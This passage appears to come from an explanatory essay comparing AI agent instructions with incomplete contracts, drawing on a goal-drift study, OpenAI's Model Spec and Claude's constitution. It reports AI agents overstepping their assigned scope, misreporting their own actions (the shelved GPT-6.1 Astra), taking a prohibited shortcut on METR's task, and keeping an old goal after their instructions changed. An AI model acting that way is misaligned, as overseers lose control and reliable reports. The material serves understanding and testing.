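An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually depart from it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift by where the money was:

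drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total money

If the agent has $80 of every $100 in the right stocks, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A drift of 0 means all the money is in the right stocks.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten more steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

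These models had the same clear goal in their instructions as before, but the record of earlier actions was different. Some of them continued the pattern in that record, much as the agent in the sphere game followed its bad partner. Results from a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether more explicit instructions would help. One version added a line requiring the agent to use its entire budget, including the value of stocks it already held. Without that line, an agent could reasonably put new money into profitable stocks and leave the old investments alone. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly without the line but consistently with it, so its drift seems to have come mostly from a gap in the instructions. The other models improved little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly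 worse.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the goal partway through a run by editing the original instructions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. An engineer who changes a brief halfway through a job may therefore do better to start a new agent with the corrected brief and a short account of the work so far, although the study didn't test that. A long record of the previous agent's actions could carry its mistakes over to the new one.

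### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also respond by not releasing a model. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October, for more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026, relaying a Wall Street Journal report).

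OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that one covered staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other covered how the model reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests and had tried to act beyond its assigned tasks.

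These accounts include neither failure rates nor the wording of the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how clearly the tests stated each limit. Still, although OpenAI's *Model Spec* recommends recording an agent's scope in structured fields, the company evidently did not think better customer briefs would make this model safe enough to release.

The decision also shows that a newer model can be worse at staying within its limits. A company that has tested a brief with one model should retest it with the next model before switching, and include at least one task that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule.

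## How gaps in contracts and in agent instructions are filled

Even a brief tested with several models will leave something out, because nobody can write instructions for every event. Contracts also have gaps, and courts have developed rules for filling them.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation that might arise. In practice, all contracts are incomplete. People can't foresee everything, and some events they do foresee aren't worth a clause. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost one side £50,000. The expected loss is £50, but a lawyer might charge £600 to write a clause about it. People also leave out promises that a court couldn't check, such as a promise to be enthusiastic, and sometimes avoid a subject because raising it could endanger the deal.

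### How a court completes a silent clause

Suppose the ticket company hires Dana, a freelance systems administrator. A clause in her contract requires her to "remove preview deployments that are no longer in use", but doesn't mention databases. She deletes one deployment along with its database, where the design team kept six weeks of test results. The company sues her for the cost of repeating the tests.

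The rules vary between countries, but a court would probably start with what the words would have meant to a reasonable person who knew the background. If administrators ordinarily count a database as part of a deployment, Dana has a good defence.

If the words don't settle the matter, earlier dealings between the parties might. Perhaps Dana had done the same job three times and kept the databases each time, and the company had paid her without comment. Trade custom can also help, so experts might testify about whether administrators normally back up data before removing it. The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in the United States, ranks express terms above earlier dealings, and earlier dealings above trade custom.

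A court can also add an implied term, one that the parties never wrote down. English judges do this only if the contract would make no commercial sense without the term, or if the term is so obvious that both sides would have said "of course". Fairness alone isn't enough. Legislation adds other terms, including a duty on businesses in England to provide services with reasonable care and skill. That duty is probably the company's best argument, because a careful administrator would have made a backup.

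Many legal systems also require good faith, although English law has no such general duty. Good faith would matter if Dana's fee depended on how much storage she freed and she had deleted the database to earn more.

If the clause still has two plausible meanings, the court may choose the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. This rule encourages clear drafting and protects people who had to accept someone else's form. The company wrote this clause, so the rule would favour Dana. Courts mostly treat the rule as a last resort, especially between businesses of similar bargaining power.

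Most gap-filling terms are defaults, which the parties can replace with their own wording, but some are mandatory. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, for example, the parties can't agree to drop the duty of good faith.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, apply these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training. Employers and AI designers both want more than they manage to write down, for similar reasons.

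In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and finds a vase in its path that nobody mentioned. If the robot can carry 11 boxes an hour by knocking the vase over, or 10 by going around it, it earns more reward by knocking it over. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would go around it, because people know that employers, courts and neighbours disapprove of breaking other people's things.

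Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work largely because of this outside structure of law and culture, which supplies the missing terms. To use it, an AI system would need to predict which actions people would treat as wrong, and to count that disapproval as a cost even when its reward function doesn't mention it. A simple version might be:

value of an action = stated reward − chance that people condemn it × penalty

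If the robot estimates a 90% chance that people would condemn breaking the vase, and the penalty is worth 50 boxes, the values are

through the vase: 11 − 0.9 × 50 = −34
around the vase: 10 − 0 = 10

so it goes around.

Economists warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. A worker with a large bonus for speed may neglect quality, so a weaker incentive can produce better work overall. Acceptance criteria for an AI agent's work carry the same risk if they cover only the parts of a job that software can test.

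*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) takes up the parallel and notes that contracts built like reward functions tend to end up "complex and strange". In a talk listed as Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, Hadfield later presented the argument as a shift from asking how to embed a particular set of values in AI agents to asking how to fit the agents into human institutions.

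### Objections to the parallel

An employer gives a contract to someone who already has values. If the contract doesn't mention the vase, ordinary decency still guides the worker, but a robot that learned only from its reward function has no other guide. This difference seriously weakens the comparison between contracts and reward functions. It matters less when comparing contracts with briefs, because a language model has learned a great deal about human norms from text before it receives a brief. In this respect, it is more like Dana than like the robot.

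Norms also differ between organizations. Staff at the ticket company may regard previews as disposable, while a hospital's IT department keeps a copy of everything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the related point that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values are right. Even if an agent only has to predict how the relevant community would judge an action, as a defender of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could argue, it still has to work out which community that is, and a short brief may not identify it.

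A model can also identify a norm without following it. OpenAI's o3 kept taking a shortcut on METR's task even when the brief prohibited it, so predicting more accurately what people would condemn might not have changed its behaviour. Developers would have to train a model to give norms enough weight, and the reward function for that training would also be incomplete.

### What fills the gaps for present agents

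An agent fills most gaps in a brief with habits from its training. An agent that has seen thousands of cleanup tasks will have a usual way of doing them, whether or not that way suits the ticket company.

The harness fills other gaps. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who has selected "auto-apply code" in a coding app and asks for a fix to a memory leak. The agent edits the code directly because the user already gave permission by selecting that setting. A user who left the setting on after an earlier job would give the same permission without thinking about it.

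Developers' published rules affect models' behavior mainly through training. OpenAI writes its Model Spec primarily for people to read, and usually aims to keep it up to three months ahead of what its models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the current edition.

### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

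OpenAI released the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice. The examples in the 2025 edition are therefore still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, although some details may have changed.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London, giving the dates and the area but no budget. In the approved reply, the agent proposes non-stop flights, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before booking anything. The agent drafts the missing terms much as a consulting firm would propose a scope of work.

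Once the user and the agent have agreed on a scope, the agent must keep to it even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. It can ask for a wider scope. Any agents it delegates to must work within the same limits. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial steps, because users may start approving everything automatically.

Within the scope, the agent should prefer steps it can undo to steps the user would have to undo. Before doing something irreversible, it might make a backup, try a dry run or record how to repair the damage. At the ticket company, this could mean stopping a preview for a week before deleting it.

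In 2025, controlling side effects was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. The 2026 edition made it a user-level rule, which an explicit instruction can override. In contract terms, OpenAI turned a mandatory term into a default. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorize. The part that remains at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

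Other additions resemble the sources a court would use in Dana's case. A new section covers how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to infer what a user wants, much as a court would use earlier dealings. The details of a request should override that history, just as express terms override earlier dealings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default of following relevant social and professional norms, which is close to trade custom and to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed. OpenAI also added that a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

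### How Anthropic's constitution compares

Anthropic relies more on judgment and wants its models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Its earlier guidelines worked poorly in situations they didn't cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). In January 2026, the company replaced them with Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

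| When the instructions leave open... | OpenAI's *Model Spec* and its commentary | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary detail | Assume the user wants what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions | Consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards, and read the request neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Whether to do something irreversible | Keep the possible irreversible cost low, and ask if the goal is unclear | Take special care, and consider pausing for confirmation just before the act |
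| Whether to do something useful that nobody requested | Stay within the agreed scope, and ask to widen it | Stay within what the user has authorized; for example, mention other bugs without necessarily fixing them |
| How to apply the document itself | Use its stated overall goals to resolve the ambiguity | Follow the best interpretation of its spirit |

An agent following either document would probably respond to the engineer's five-word instruction in the same way. It would look at the deployments, notice that "old" could mean several things, and check before deleting anything. The documents' emphasis differs more for long jobs, where OpenAI stresses agreeing on limits in advance and Anthropic suggests finding ways to keep working while a question is pending, such as making choices that are easy to undo.

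Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. But OpenAI has moved towards judgment in some respects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says one reason for the update is good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address.

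Specific rules make an agent's behavior easier for a delegator to predict, but judgment handles unforeseen cases better. Judgment is harder to rely on if the delegator can't understand the document that guides it. The law professor Yuval Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic considers Claude's constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a more suitable version.

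### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

Dana could have refused the clause, asked for more money or proposed her own wording. An AI agent can ask questions, but it isn't protecting interests of its own, so reading an ambiguous brief against its drafter makes little sense. The engineer who wrote the brief would also suffer from the mistake. A more useful rule would be for the agent to choose the reading that permits less. If "old" could mean either three previews or those three plus eight others, the agent should delete the three and ask about the other eight.

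The legal rule fits a vendor's permission screen or published policy better, because the vendor wrote the text and the user only accepted it. A court deciding who should pay for an accident could reasonably interpret an unclear setting in the user's favour.

An agent decides what "old" means in seconds, usually with nobody present to argue for another reading, whereas a court would hear Dana's case months or years later, with evidence and arguments from both sides. The company might later sue the agent's vendor, but a judgment on the companies' rights and duties wouldn't restore the database or change how the agent interprets its next brief.

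One agent's interpretation also wouldn't guide the next agent's. If an agent asks what "old" means and the engineer answers "closed for more than 30 days", another agent will know this only if someone records it. The engineer can add the answer to AGENTS.md as a sort of local precedent, but this won't give other companies the network benefits that a court ruling on standard wording can. Even the same model may interpret a vague brief differently across repeated attempts, as AM-Bench showed.

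OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that also needs something like case law, and the Spec's worked examples partly serve that purpose. Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already determine the answers to many of the new examples, so those examples offer little guidance on difficult cases. Easy court cases seldom make useful precedents for the same reason.

New contract law often doesn't apply to existing contracts, but a model update can immediately change how an agent interprets an existing brief. The 2025 edition of the Spec required each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones, so a company using two OpenAI models could have the same template interpreted under two sets of rules. OpenAI lists its deliberate changes in a public changelog. It acknowledges that training can also introduce accidental changes, which are harder to spot.

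### Shared tests in place of precedents

Tests could provide some of the stability that contracts get from courts. Suppose the companies that share a template agree that "leave attached data alone" covers databases, stored files and backups. They could build 20 small test systems, each with a different temptation to delete something, and run every new model 15 times on each. If a model deleted no data in any of the 300 runs, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on its true error rate, with 95% confidence:

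3 ÷ 300 = 1%

This treats the runs as independent and applies only to situations like those in the tests. A company that uses the line 1,000 times a month could still have up to about ten errors. But the results would show which models interpret the line as intended and whether another wording works better across all of them.

OpenAI has published a similar suite, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of examples to check its models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The suite tests OpenAI's rules, so users of a template would need to write tests for their own wording.

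Shared test suites would also need maintenance. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, describes changing a shopping-cart policy from 30 to 90 days. The conditions that the tests checked didn't include the new number, so the old tests still passed, and every requirement was still linked to its tests. If a shared suite had the same fault, many companies could wrongly trust its results.

Developers might also train their models on public tests, which would raise scores without necessarily improving behaviour elsewhere. Keeping some tests private would help. For a failed test to have any effect, a company has to act on it, for example by keeping the old model until the new one passes or the template's wording has changed.

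Somebody must also decide which reading is right. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance even for developers' own specifications in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, and templates for individual tasks have no obvious authority either. A template's maintainers could take on that role by collecting disputed readings from users, publishing a decision on each with reasons, and adding a test for it. The engineer and Dana's successors could then look up whether a preview includes its database.
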